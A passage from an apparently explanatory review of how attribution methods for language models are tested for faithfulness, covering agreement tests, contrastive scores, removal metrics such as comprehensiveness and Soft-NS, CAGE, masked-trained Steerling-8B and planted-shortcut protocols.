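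A heat map can pass this test without giving the subject the highest score. One newspaper sentence begins "The fact that this happened two years ago and there was a recovery". A smaller version of the transformer correctly predicted a singular verb, which agrees with "fact". All three methods gave the highest score to "recovery", but their heat maps pass because "recovery" is also singular. The methods may have been wrong, or the model may have predicted the right verb form by using the wrong noun. Ding and Koehn took the second possibility seriously, and noted that researchers usually assume a model that gets agreement right has used the grammatical cue.

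They ran two tests of faithfulness. One replaces nouns with others of the same number or gender, turning "The nun bought the son a gift because" into "The woman bought the boy a gift because", and correlates the scores for the two versions. The other trains a smaller model to imitate the original and correlates the two models' scores for the same text. With SmoothGrad on the transformer, the correlations were between 0.57 and 0.78 in both tests. With SmoothGrad on the LSTM, 98% of the heat maps for the gender templates passed the plausibility test, but their correlation with the smaller LSTM's heat maps was only 0.07 for feminine predictions and 0.14 for masculine ones.

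So a heat map that fits the grammar need not be stable. These correlations also don't measure faithfulness directly, since a useless method that always coloured the second word of the sentence would get a perfect correlation. And as Ding and Koehn say, their two tests correspond to the first two assumptions that Jacovi and Goldberg identified, so the objections to those assumptions apply here too.

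Ding and Koehn advise researchers to run checks like theirs on the exact model they are studying before drawing conclusions about its reasoning from any attribution method. Testing the exact model matters because integrated gradients passed 80% of the time on the number templates with the four-layer QRNN, but 98% with a three-layer QRNN trained to imitate it.

### Why related words get the credit

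One cause is that transformers mix information between word positions, which also made attention heat maps unreliable. After a few layers, the position of "cabinet" may contain the fact that the subject is plural. A method that scores positions inside the network can then credit "cabinet" with information that came from "keys".

Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, followed this process in a small Qwen model that wrote "First" instead of the correct opening double angle bracket. In layer 16, the score at the position of an earlier bracket sign jumped from 6.72 to 14.0, because that position had taken up influence from words before it, including "brackets such as". Anyone who stopped at layer 16 would credit the sign with influence that partly belongs to those words. Tracing the scores back to the input avoids this in principle, but methods that do so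 have to simplify the network.

Several words can also carry the same information. In "These keys to the cabinet are", both "these" and "keys" are plural, so removing one word at a time can miss both, as it would with "mediocre" and "bad" in the film review. *Rationales for Sequential Predictions* (Vafa, Blei and colleagues, 2021) avoids this problem by starting with no words and adding, at each step, the word that most increases the probability of the predicted word. The aim is to find the smallest set of words from which the model would still make the same prediction. GPT-2 needed only "Supreme", "Court", "challenge" and "the" to predict "constitutionality" in a sentence about a death penalty case. But there may be several equally small sets, and the search returns only one. If "these" is enough to get "are", the search stops there and leaves "keys" uncoloured, even if the model used both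 words when it read the whole sentence.

Redundancy causes similar trouble for methods that trace a model's output to its training documents rather than to input words. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models on invented facts so that they would know which documents contained each fact. Redundant documents and documents with misleadingly similar wording both consistently made the tracing less accurate.

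The remaining cause, which led Ding and Koehn to replace the last layer, is that an ordinary score measures how much each word contributed to the prediction of "are", while the reader usually wants to know why the model predicted "are" instead of "is". In an invented example, "cabinet" raises the model's score for "are" by 1.5 and its score for "is" by 1.7, because a verb is likely to come next. "Keys" raises the score for "are" by 1.0 and lowers the score for "is" by 1.0. An ordinary heat map for "are" therefore ranks "cabinet", the distractor, above "keys". Both words' scores are correct, but "cabinet" mostly made some verb likely.

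Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, solve this by subtracting the score for the alternative. For ablation, the contrastive score of word i is

φᵢ = [f_are(x) − f_are(x without word i)] − [f_is(x) − f_is(x without word i)]

where f_are and f_is are the model's scores for the two verbs. In the example, "cabinet" now gets 1.5 − 1.7 = −0.2 and "keys" gets 1.0 − (−1.0) = 2.0. For gradient methods, one takes the slope of f_are − f_is instead of the slope of f_are. Nothing in the model has to change.

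The choice of alternative can change which words a contrastive heat map highlights. GPT-2 continued "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". Yin and Neubig found that an ordinary gradient-times-input heat map usually puts the most weight on the word just before the prediction, here "from", which explains little beyond the ending "-ing". When they contrasted "barking" with "crying", the heat map highlighted "dog", and when they contrasted it with "walking", it highlighted "stop". All three heat maps can be right, so readers need to know the alternative to interpret a contrastive one.

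Yin and Neubig tested the idea with GPT-2 and a similar model, GPT-Neo, on twelve sets of 1,000 sentence pairs, each pair differing in one grammatical detail. Overall, contrastive scores matched the words that decide the grammar better than ordinary scores did, and ordinary scores were not always better than random ones. For most methods, the contrastive advantage grew with the distance between the deciding word and the prediction. Ten graduate students also guessed which of two words GPT-2 had predicted. They were right 61.4% of the time without an explanation, 64.0% with ordinary gradient times input and 65.6% with the contrastive version. The gain in accuracy is small, and neither experiment measures faithfulness.

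Contrast does not make every method work, either. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, computed contrastive scores on a dataset of 29,000 natural sentences and counted how often the subject was among the two highest-scoring tokens (words or pieces of words). They focused mainly on methods that pass the output back through the network layer by layer and divide it up at each step. Two of these, ALTI-Logit and LRP, treat the attention weights as fixed numbers and so leave out a word's influence on those weights, while AttnLRP includes it.

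| Method | GPT-2 small | Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | 0.867 | 0.690 |
| LRP | 0.738 | 0.690 |
| AttnLRP | 0.705 | 0.884 |
| Gradient times input | 0.262 | 0.365 |
| Random scores | 0.277 | 0.241 |

AttnLRP was the best of the three methods on Llama and the worst on GPT-2. Arras and colleagues could not explain why the order changed. Contrastive gradient times input was no better than chance on GPT-2.

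### What grammar cannot settle

Arras and colleagues treat the subject of the verb as the ground truth, and they scored only the sentences in which the model predicted the right verb. But the subject is the word a competent writer of English would use to choose the verb, which may not be the word the model used. Labels can also mark the wrong subject. An earlier benchmark labeled the first subject in each sentence, even when it belonged to another verb. ALTI-Logit's ranking score on GPT-2 small was about 0.60 with those labels and 0.81 with corrected ones.

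A model can choose the right verb for another reason. Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, found that GPT-2 preferred the correct verb more strongly after plural subjects than after singular ones, whatever the sentence structure. They suggested that GPT-2 may treat the plural as a default. A model with a strong enough default would write "The keys to the cabinet are" while barely using the word "keys". Highlighting "keys" as the reason for "are" would then be wrong, even though "keys" is the grammatical subject.

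A model may also use a word that it should have ignored. If it writes "The keys to the cabinet is", a highlight on "cabinet" may be right, and a method that always highlighted "keys" would hide the mistake. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) notes that language models do worse at subject-verb agreement when a distracting noun stands between the subject and the verb, which may mean that they rely on surface patterns and not on a general rule. *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence* (2026) adds that errors generally increase with the number of such nouns, in people as well as in models. According to *Diverging Transformer Predictions for Human Sentence Processing* (2026), large language models reliably predict how these nouns affect people in sentences of the "keys to the cabinet" type.

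To find out which noun a model relied on, one can change the number of each noun in turn and see what happens to the verb. A convenient measure is the log-odds of "are" against "is":

L = log [ p(are) / p(is) ]

L is positive when the model prefers "are" and negative when it prefers "is". The table gives invented values for three imaginary models.

| Beginning of the sentence | Model A | Model B | Model C |
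|---|---|---|---|
| The keys to the cabinet | +3.0 | −1.0 | +1.2 |
| The key to the cabinet | −3.5 | −2.0 | +0.9 |
| The keys to the cabinets | +3.8 | +2.6 | +1.3 |
| The key to the cabinets | −2.5 | +1.5 | +1.0 |

When model A continues "The keys to the cabinet", changing "keys" to "key" lowers L by 6.5, and changing "cabinet" to "cabinets" raises it by only 0.8. Model A writes "are" because of "keys", and "cabinet" makes "are" slightly less likely. In model B, the same changes move L by 1.0 and 3.6. Model B mostly follows the nearest noun, so it writes "is", and a heat map should highlight "cabinet". In model C, the changes move L by only 0.3 and 0.1. Model C also correctly writes "are", but it would have written "are" after "key" too. A heat map with "keys" in bright red would therefore be accurate for model A but misleading for model C.

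All four beginnings are ordinary English, so the models are never given a damaged sentence. The swap test covers only one property. Model C may well use "keys" in other ways, such as to predict that the keys are on the table. When two words carry the same information, as in "these keys", the swap has to change both. Results for one pair of nouns may not hold for others, so a real test needs many sentences.

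Finlayson and colleagues ran this kind of test on five sizes of GPT-2, with 300 sentence beginnings for each structure. They changed the number of the subject and measured the total effect, which for a single sentence equals e^Δ − 1, where Δ is the resulting change in log-odds. Model A's change of 6.5 would give a total effect of about 664. In simple sentences such as "The athlete confuses", GPT-2's average was between 1,000 and 5,000, depending on model size, while models with random parameters stayed near zero. The effect was smaller when another noun came between the subject and verb. Two adverbs in between, as in "The father openly and deliberately avoids", made it larger, although they separate the subject and verb by as many words as a phrase like "behind the cars". On average, GPT-2 relied heavily on the subject, so an explanation that highlights the subject will often be accurate,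 but its accuracy still depends on the particular sentence.

### Replacing words with fluent alternatives

The swap test works because it is clear what to swap. A film review has no single property like grammatical number, and deleting words can leave a text unlike anything in the model's training data. Vafa and colleagues give an extreme example: when GPT-2 is given only the word "the", placed somewhere other than at the start of the text, its top prediction for the next word is another "the".

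In *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024) had a second language model, the editor, replace tokens in the first model's input. An attribution method first picks the 10% of tokens that it rates as most favouring the model's label over the runner-up. These tokens are blanked out, and the editor fills the gaps so that the text fits the runner-up label. If the first model's label does not change, the procedure blanks out another 10% and tries again, stopping at 50%. An attribution method counts as more faithful if fewer tokens have to be replaced to change the label.

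The edited texts were much more natural than texts with deletions. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh called a text out-of-distribution if the model assigned it a lower probability than it assigned to 99% of the original texts. For an instruction-tuned Gemma model and short film reviews, deleting the highlighted words made 20 to 81% of the texts out-of-distribution, depending on the attribution method. Replacing the words with a mask or unknown-word symbol made at least 93% out-of-distribution, while using three different editors made 1 to 11% out-of-distribution. A second Gemma model, trained specifically to classify these reviews, assigned low probabilities to few of the altered texts, whichever way the words were replaced. For the instruction-tuned model, the ranking of attribution methods was also fairly consistent across editors, whereas deletion and the symbols gave conflicting rankings.

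The attribution methods did less well. On short reviews, the specially trained model changed its label after edits to an average of 33.5% of tokens when they were chosen by gradient size, and 44.6% when they were chosen at random. These averages are for one of the editors and count failures as 50%. For the instruction-tuned model, the best figure was 40.8%, compared with 44.8% for random choice. On news articles, no method consistently beat random choice for that model. Integrated gradients was close to random choice in several comparisons, but Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh computed it with only five steps, far fewer than its inventors recommend, so the poor results may be due to the small number of steps rather than the method.

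In fluent replacement, the new word can itself change the label, a problem the swap test mostly avoids. An editor can turn a good review into a bad one by replacing a harmless word with "dreadful", but this doesn't show that the original word was a reason for the label. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh also warn that the editor may exploit shortcuts in the model whose label it is meant to change. Comparing every method with random choice helps, because the editor has the same freedom when words are chosen at random. But a low percentage still depends on both what the model used and what the editor could do with the gaps.

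### Distractors in longer texts

Other tests use whole sentences or passages as distractors. Vafa and colleagues introduced one in which unrelated sentences separate two connected words, such as "Japan" and "Tokyo". *ReAGent* (2024) repeated it, measuring how often the highlight included the connected word and how often it avoided the distractors. Attention rollout, which combines attention weights across layers, was better than Vafa and colleagues' search at avoiding distractors, and a gradient-based approximation of Shapley values found the connected word about as often as the search did.

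Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026) built 2,000 short texts for *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, each made of a piece of a story, a science passage containing an answer, and a question. One begins with a woman returning to her village after a storm, continues with photosynthesis, and asks where in a plant it mainly takes place. They scored each method by taking the share of its attribution on the relevant science words and subtracting the share on the story. Integrated gradients and attention rollout had negative scores on all four models, meaning they put more attribution on the story than on the relevant science words.

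These results need caution. The science passage always comes second, so a method that favours recent words has an advantage. GPT-4o and GPT-5 chose the relevant words by judging the text, which doesn't show what the tested models used. The numbers also don't fit the definition. Pramanik and colleagues report values from 4.25 to 5.10 for their own method, HETA, but its result could not be higher than 1, because HETA never gives negative scores and the attributions for each text are supposed to add up to 1.

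Distractor passages can also influence a model's output. *The Intrusion Pathway* (2026) found that irrelevant context made language models perform worse and that attribution to distractor words rose at the same time, even compared with neutral filler text of the same length. Marking down an explanation method whenever it highlights a distractor would penalise it for detecting such an influence.

Tan and colleagues avoided part of this problem by starting from mistakes that models made on standard benchmarks. For each mistake, they looked for the first wrong token and an alternative that would have corrected the output, then computed contrastive scores for the pair. They found a clean pair in only 17 to 41% of cases, depending on the benchmark. In one case, a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters was writing a program to list the even digits between two numbers, a and b, given in either order.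 It started the range at a instead of at the smaller number. The heat map showed a high score for "(a" in the first line of the program, and the model seems to have copied from there. In the version with 8 billion parameters, the same token had much less influence.

Two of the researchers sorted such cases by hand into relevant words with too little weight and irrelevant words with too much, and these categories again depend on what people think the model should have used. But the researchers also masked the highest-scoring tokens, and masking about two on average was enough to make the model drop the wrong token. For many of the mathematical mistakes, neither the heat map nor the more detailed tracing through the layers helped explain the error. In one case, a model wrote 1.0175 to the power of 20 as about 1.40 instead of 1.41, an error that probably wasn't caused by any word in the question.

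## Removing the highlighted words

Tan and colleagues checked their heat maps by masking the highest-scoring tokens and seeing whether the model still made the same mistake. Most tests of attribution methods work this way. If a method has found the words a model relied on, the model should lose confidence when those words are removed and keep most of it when only those words remain. The test doesn't require anyone to decide which words should matter, as Ding and Koehn did with cues and distractors, and a program can run it on thousands of texts. But it gives the model text with words missing, and much of the research on the test has tried to address this problem.

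### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

The standard version of the test comes from *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark that compares explanations on seven language tasks. Let f(x) be the model's confidence in the label it predicted for the text x, and let r be the highlight. Then

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without r)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(r alone)

Comprehensiveness measures how much the model's confidence falls when the highlighted words are removed, so a high value is good. Sufficiency measures how much it falls when the model sees only the highlighted words, so a low value is good, although the name suggests the opposite.

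Suppose a classifier is 0.90 confident that this review is favourable: "The plot is thin, but the acting is superb and I laughed throughout." An attribution method highlights "superb" and "laughed". The classifier's confidence falls to 0.35 when those two words are removed and to 0.80 when only they are kept. Comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.35 = 0.55, where higher is better, and sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10, where lower is better, so both results are good.

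Each measure can detect something that the other misses. A highlight that covers the whole review has a perfect sufficiency of 0, but doesn't show which words mattered. In the review that called a film "mediocre, maybe even bad", highlighting only "bad" would give a low comprehensiveness, but the good sufficiency would show that the word was enough for the prediction. ERASER averages the scores for the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of words, so that methods don't gain by highlighting more.

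The numbers also need a baseline. If most reviews in the training data were favourable, the classifier might give an empty text a confidence of 0.80 too. The sufficiency of 0.10 would then be no evidence about "superb" and "laughed". If removing any two words brought the confidence down to about 0.40, most of the fall of 0.55 would depend little on which words were removed. Basu and Chakraborty's comparison with random words guards against this.

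### Broken text

The main objection to the test is that removing words creates out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike the model's training data. Real reviews don't contain sentences like "the acting is and I throughout". When the confidence falls to 0.35, the model may have relied on the removed words for its favourable verdict, or it may be reacting to a nonsensical sentence, and the score doesn't distinguish between these causes. Damaged texts like this were common in Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh's tests of an instruction-tuned model.

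Removing words damages the text, which can itself lower the model's confidence. The size of this effect depends on which words are missing, so it may not cancel out when researchers compare two methods. A method can get a high comprehensiveness score by picking words that hold the sentence together, whether or not the model used them as reasons. Sufficiency has a similar weakness, because a highlight made of neighbouring words leaves a more normal text than one scattered across a page.

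### Retraining after removal

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2019) proposed retraining the model after removing the highlighted parts of its data. The experiments used images, but the procedure can also be applied to text. First, an attribution method scores the parts of every example in the training and test data. The experimenters then remove the highest-scoring parts of each example, train a new model from scratch on the altered training data, and measure its accuracy on the altered test data. Because the new model was trained only on altered examples, the test examples resemble its training data. If its accuracy falls further than it does after random removal, the removed parts must have carried information about the label. Several popular methods, including integrated gradients, did no better than random removal in this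 test.

The weakness of retraining is that it tests a new model instead of the one whose predictions needed explaining. Suppose the rating "9/10" always appears together with the word "superb" in a set of reviews, and a classifier relies entirely on the rating. A faithful method highlights "9/10". When the rating is removed, the new classifier learns to use "superb" and is as accurate as the old one, so the faithful method fails the test. A method that highlighted both would pass, although the original classifier never used "superb". Retraining measures how much information about the label the highlighted parts contain, but a model may not use all of that information. Images can be so redundant that Hooker and colleagues' classifiers stayed fairly accurate even after training on images with 90% of the pixels removed at random.

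The pattern of gaps can also reveal the answer. If a method highlights long passages in bad reviews and single words in good ones, a new classifier can learn to tell the reviews apart by counting the gaps. Each combination of method and amount removed also requires training another model, which is hardly practical for large language models.

To explain commercial models that return only text, Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, train a second model to score how well a response fits a prompt, and use it to learn which prompt sentences matter. To keep the second model reliable on prompts with missing sentences, they can periodically send such prompts to the original model and update the second model on the responses. This retrains only the second model, so the original is still responding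 to a kind of prompt that may not have been in its training data.

### Soft removal

Another reply avoids the sharp line between highlighted words and the rest by removing words at random. *ReAGent* used two measures that do this, Soft-NS for sufficiency and Soft-NC for comprehensiveness. Each word has a score between 0 and 1. For Soft-NS, the score is the word's chance of staying in the text, so a word with a score of 0.8 stays four times out of five on average. When a word is removed, zeros replace its embedding. For Soft-NC, the score is the chance of removal, so the same word stays only one time out of five.

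As Huang and Chan set them out, both measures compare the model's probabilities for the next token before and after the lottery. They use the Hellinger distance,

H(P, Q) = √( ½ Σ (√pᵢ − √qᵢ)² )

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The distance is 0 if the two sets of probabilities are identical and 1 if they have no possible token in common. Let D₀ be the distance between the original output and the output for a text made entirely of zeros. Then

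Soft-NS = max(0, D₀ − D_keep) / D₀

Soft-NC = D_remove / D₀

where D_keep is the distance after a lottery that favours high-scoring words, and D_remove the distance after one that works against them. High values are good for both. Dividing by D₀ supplies the comparison with an empty text that plain sufficiency lacks.

The random draw uses the whole range of scores and needs no cut-off. It may not solve the problem of broken text, though, because in this formulation each word either stays whole or turns into zeros, so every draw still produces a text with holes. Huang and Chan acknowledge that the altered inputs may differ from natural text.

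Their own objection is that the comparison is unfair, because the average score determines how many words stay in the text, and attribution methods differ widely in their average scores. Suppose one method gives the five words of a text the scores 0.8, 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2, and another gives the squares of those numbers, 0.64, 0.16, 0.16, 0.04 and 0.04. Both rank the words identically, but the first keeps two words on average and the second barely more than one, so the first will usually preserve the output better and get a higher Soft-NS.

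Huang and Chan showed how large this effect can be on long film reviews with a Llama model.

| Method | Words kept on average | Soft-NS |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 |
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 |
| DeepLIFT | 20 | 0.087 |
| Gradient size | 21 | 0.087 |
| Gradient times input | 19 | 0.086 |
| Attention, last layer | 17 | 0.052 |
| Value zeroing | 8 | 0.032 |

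Random scores came second, ahead of every established method. The two methods that kept the most words took the first two places, and the two that kept the fewest came last. (Value zeroing blanks a token inside the network and measures the effect. Grad-ELLM is Huang and Chan's own method.)

### An equal share of words

The correction makes every method keep the same expected share of words, π. It raises each score s to a power α, which a computer finds by trial, such that

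(1/m) Σ sᵢ^α = π

for a text of m words. With a target of 0.4, the first method in the five-word example needs no change, because its average is already 0.4. The second needs α = ½, which turns its scores back into 0.8, 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2. The two methods then get the same result, as they should. Huang and Chan repeat this for shares from 5 to 95%, with 15 draws for each, and summarise a method by the area under the resulting curve. The power never changes the order of the words. It also cannot lift a score of exactly zero, so a method that gives many words a zero may be unable to reach a large share.

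The correction nearly reversed the ranking. On the same long reviews, attention and value zeroing had the two highest Soft-NS scores on both Llama and Mistral, and random scores came last. Grad-ELLM fell from first to third on one model and fifth on the other. Averaged over all five datasets, random scores were again last on both models. Grad-ELLM was seventh of the nine methods on both, but the top seven scored within 0.02 of each other, so their order means little.

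The corrected Soft-NC is less reassuring. On average, random scores beat three methods on one model and two on the other. On single-sentence reviews, random scores ranked first of all nine methods on one model and second on the other. Huang and Chan also found that most methods beat random scores only when the share π was above one half. They could not tell whether this was because the model needs more context for the task or because the methods put the top words in the wrong order. Either way, the finding matters to people reading heat maps, because they look at the few brightest words rather than the brighter half of the page.

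Some Soft-NC scores also suggest that broken text is still affecting the results. A score above 1 means that a partly blanked text changed the output more than a completely blanked one. On the yes-or-no questions, removing words at random gave an average score of 1.888 on one model, almost twice the change from removing them all. Lost information can't easily explain this, because removing some of the words can't lose more information than removing all of them.

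The ranking also changes with details of the test. After removing words, researchers can let the model recompute its attention weights or hold them at their original values. Recomputing them shows what the model would do with the remaining words, while holding them fixed stays closer to the original computation. Grad-ELLM had the best average Soft-NC on both models when the weights could change, but came seventh on one model when the weights were fixed. In an ordinary deletion test, which removed words in steps of 5% and counted how often the label changed, value zeroing did best on Llama and attention did best on Mistral. Grad-ELLM also had an advantage in the main comparison because Huang and Chan tried several values for the number of layers it combined and kept the best-performing one for each dataset and model.

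Using equal shares removes a real bias, and anyone who uses soft removal should apply this correction. But the correction does not produce a stable ranking.

### Forty wins out of forty

A method could avoid this uncertainty by winning every comparison. In *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, Walker and Ewetz (2025) report that CAGE, which explains answers that a model reaches in several written steps, nearly does so.

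The usual approach scores the sentences of the prompt by their direct influence on the answer. It ignores influence that passes through the model's own intermediate sentences. Suppose a prompt has two sentences, and the model writes an intermediate sentence before its answer. The intermediate sentence gets 0.9 of its influence from the first prompt sentence and 0.1 from the second. The answer gets 0.1 directly from the first, 0.3 directly from the second and 0.6 from the intermediate sentence. Counting only direct influence, the second prompt sentence looks three times as important as the first. CAGE passes the 0.6 back to the prompt:

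first sentence: 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.64

second sentence: 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.36

For longer answers, CAGE puts all the direct influences into a matrix A and adds up the paths of every length, A + A² + A³ and so on, which equals A(I − A)⁻¹. Before doing this, it sets negative scores to zero and then scales each sentence's incoming influences to add up to 1. Because it drops the negative scores, CAGE cannot show that a sentence counted against the answer. Walker and Ewetz present the graph as a simplified picture of how influence spreads, not as a description of the model's internal computation.

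CAGE can start from any attribution method, and it was tested with five. The test replaces prompt sentences with end-of-sequence tokens, starting with the highest-scoring sentence, and tracks the probability of the original output. The faster it falls, the better the score. The five methods were compared with and without CAGE on two datasets and two models, with two ways of scoring the fall, and CAGE improved the score in all 40 comparisons. It did the same in two further sets of 40, with smaller models and with arithmetic problems.

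These 120 successes are not independent, because they repeat one change to five methods and both scores come from the same kind of deletion. They also vary in size, and an improvement from 0.448 to 0.319 counts the same as one from 0.185 to 0.184. Two of the five methods compute their scores by replacing sentences with end-of-sequence tokens, as the test itself does. A method can become good at predicting how a model reacts to that substitution without becoming as good at finding what the model used in the intact prompt.

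Walker and Ewetz's own checks give a stronger reason for caution. They tried CAGE without the rule that influences must add up to 1, and also without the rule against negative scores. In their examples, these versions went badly wrong: values grew extremely large, changes of sign wiped out the influence of key sentences, and only a sentence that was not part of the answer still looked important. Yet in a removal test on 100 questions with each of two models, the two versions beat the ordinary approach in 15 of 16 comparisons. They lost to the full CAGE in most cases, so the test does detect some of the damage. Still, a method can apparently beat the ordinary approach on this test while producing maps that its makers would not trust.

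For the arithmetic problems, Walker and Ewetz also knew which sentences were relevant, because they had inserted the words "Unrelated sentence." between the others. They measured coverage, the fraction of relevant sentences that received between half and one and a half times an equal share of the attribution. With three relevant sentences, each would need between 17% and 50% to count. CAGE improved coverage in 17 of 20 comparisons, but the results still ranged only from 0.15 to 0.64, where 1 is perfect. The best method for CAGE to start from also differs between the two tests. The table shows the results for the smaller Llama model, all with CAGE.

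| Starting method | Removal test (lower is better) | Coverage (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| ReAGent | 0.204 | 0.437 |
| Context length probing | 0.208 | 0.483 |
| Sentence replacement | 0.213 | 0.420 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.229 | 0.635 |
| Attention times integrated gradients | 0.239 | 0.621 |

The two worst methods in the removal test have the best coverage. Coverage isn't ground truth either, because it is based on the assumption that the model used every relevant sentence about equally. It would give a lower score to a faithful explanation of a model that relied mainly on one sentence. Still, a method can do perfectly in removal tests and rather poorly in other tests, and some methods that score well on removal fail to find the source of an answer when researchers have planted the fact themselves.

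CAGE's results support the narrower claim that, for a given starting method, counting indirect influence helps to find prompt sentences whose replacement disturbs the output.

### Training on text with gaps

Researchers can also change the model, rather than repair the test, so that missing words are part of its normal input. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) did this in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* with Steerling-8B, an eight-billion-parameter language model that Guide Labs built to be interpretable from the start.

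Most language models learn by predicting the next word. Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model. Training replaces a random share of the tokens with a mask symbol, and the model learns to predict the originals. To write, it starts from a block of 64 masks and fills them in one by one, beginning with the position where it is most confident. It therefore learns that a mask means "no information at this position". An ordinary model learns no such meaning for a blank or a row of zeros. When Madsen and colleagues later trained Steerling-8B to follow instructions, they masked words in the user's messages as well as in the answers, so that the model would stay used to prompts with gaps.

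They require two things of a faithful attribution. The first, agreement, is that the scores predict what happens when someone intervenes in the model or its input. If Δ is the observed change in the output and Δ̂ the change that the scores imply, then

|Δ − Δ̂| ≤ ξ

for some stated tolerance ξ. The second, validity, is that the model's training covered the altered inputs. These conditions put the objection to removal tests precisely. Comprehensiveness on an ordinary model checks for a kind of agreement, but on inputs that are not valid, so neither a good nor a bad result is easy to interpret.

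Masked training is a strong argument that masking words is a valid test. It answers the complaint about broken text better than retraining does, because it lets us test the same model that people use. But it doesn't show that the model's attributions match the effects of masking. Madsen and colleagues define input attribution as the effect of masking one token, while Steerling-8B computes it using integrated gradients with the mask as the baseline. The two can differ, as they did for "not good", where integrated gradients correctly predict the effect of removing both words but are wrong about each word alone. Integrated gradients also use blends of the mask and the real word, whereas training on masked text includes only the mask or the real word.

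The paper's evidence doesn't settle whether the input scores agree with the effects of masking, because its four measures of interpretability all concern concepts, the human-readable topics and styles that the model uses internally. Researchers could check this by masking the highest-scoring words in many prompts and comparing the change in output with the change predicted from the scores. Steerling-8B is unusually well suited to this test, since the result would not depend on how the model handles unfamiliar text.

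Even a valid removal test can miss a word the model used if other words carry the same information. Masked training may make this problem worse, because a model that has learned to restore missing words is good at guessing them from context. If someone masks "keys" in "These keys to the cabinet", the model may choose the same verb because "These" is also plural, but that doesn't prove that it ignored "keys" when the word was there.

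For concepts, agreement has a firmer basis. Just before the output, a module rewrites the model's internal state as a sum of contributions from known concepts, from further concepts that the model found for itself, and from a remainder. The score of each possible token is then exactly

score = known concepts + other concepts + remainder

so the contribution of any concept follows from arithmetic. After instruction training, the two groups of concepts together accounted for 89% of the total size of these contributions. The sum is exact whatever the concepts are called, though. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept labelled "sports" that also carries hidden information about gender. Its contribution would be numerically right and its name misleading.

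### What it costs and whether it works

Madsen and colleagues report that the basic Steerling-8B model's average performance was within about 10% of that of open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. It averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, compared with 48.2% for Llama 2 7B, 60.0% for Llama 3 8B and 67.3% for OLMo 2 7B. The gap was wider after instruction training, when Steerling-8B averaged 33.6% on six benchmarks and the five other models averaged 45.4%. Of those five, Llama 3 8B averaged 55.4%.

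It is hard to say how much of this is due to interpretability, because the models also differ in training data and computing power. In smaller experiments that kept everything else the same, adding the concept module had a small effect on how performance grew with computing power, and the penalty did not increase with size. Those experiments did not test the effect of masking. However, LLaDA 8B, another diffusion model trained on masked text, averaged 61.8% on the seven benchmarks, slightly more than Llama 3 8B, so masked training need not be a great handicap in itself.

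Too much masking did harm the model. During the main training run, the typical share of masked tokens rose from 20 to 80%. The score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, peaked around the middle of the run and then fell by about a quarter, to 29.8%. Madsen and colleagues continued from that point with two short training runs. The score rose to 41.6% in the run that spread the masked share evenly over all levels, and fell to 28.0% in the run that centred it on 80%. Developers who want a model to treat text with missing words as normal input therefore have to choose how much to mask during training, because a model that rarely sees intact text learns less.

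Jacovi and Goldberg had warned against exempting a model from testing because its designers call it inherently interpretable, and results from Steerling-8B support that warning. Every prediction passes through the model's concept module, so strengthening a concept should steer the output. Madsen and colleagues tested this with 72 random concepts on a late version from the main training run. Another language model rated the results from 0 to 2, once for the presence of the concept and once for the quality of the text. Steering scored 1.07 for the concept and 0.97 for quality. Naming and describing the concept in the prompt scored 0.91 and 1.59, which gave a better combined result, 1.156 against 1.020. About a third of the concepts, mostly rarer ones, never became active however much the researchers strengthened them.

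They traced the failure to their second condition. The model's training had not included artificially strengthened concepts, so steering was an out-of-distribution input, just as deleted words are for an ordinary model. They added four short training phases that taught the model to respond to such interventions. Together with the other changes made at that stage, this raised the combined score for steering to 1.148, still slightly below the score for prompting on the earlier version.

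## Shortcuts planted in training data

In a removal test, researchers infer which words a model used from how its output changes when words are removed. They can avoid much of this inference by deciding beforehand what the model will rely on. They put an artificial rule into the training data, confirm that the model has learned it, and check whether an attribution method highlights the words the rule depends on. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) turned this idea into a protocol for text classifiers.

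The planted rule imitates shortcuts that classifiers learn from real data. Classifiers trained on long film reviews, for example, learn to largely ignore the rest of the text when it contains a rating such as "3 out of 10". A developer might find such a shortcut with a heat map, but different methods of making one can contradict each other. Bastings and colleagues compared four heat maps of one prediction by BERT, an early transformer. The size of the gradient gave "eastwood" the highest score in the review, gradient times input and LIME gave it the lowest, and integrated gradients put it in the middle. A developer who suspected that the classifier had linked certain names with a label would not know what to conclude from these maps.

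### Building a model with a known reason

The experimenters start with a real dataset, such as film reviews labeled 0 or 1, and choose symbols that don't occur in it, here #0 and #1. They copy a random sample of the reviews, insert the symbols at random positions, and label each copy by a rule, regardless of what the review says about the film. These copies make the dataset 20% larger. A model trained on the mixture has to learn both to judge reviews and to follow the rule.

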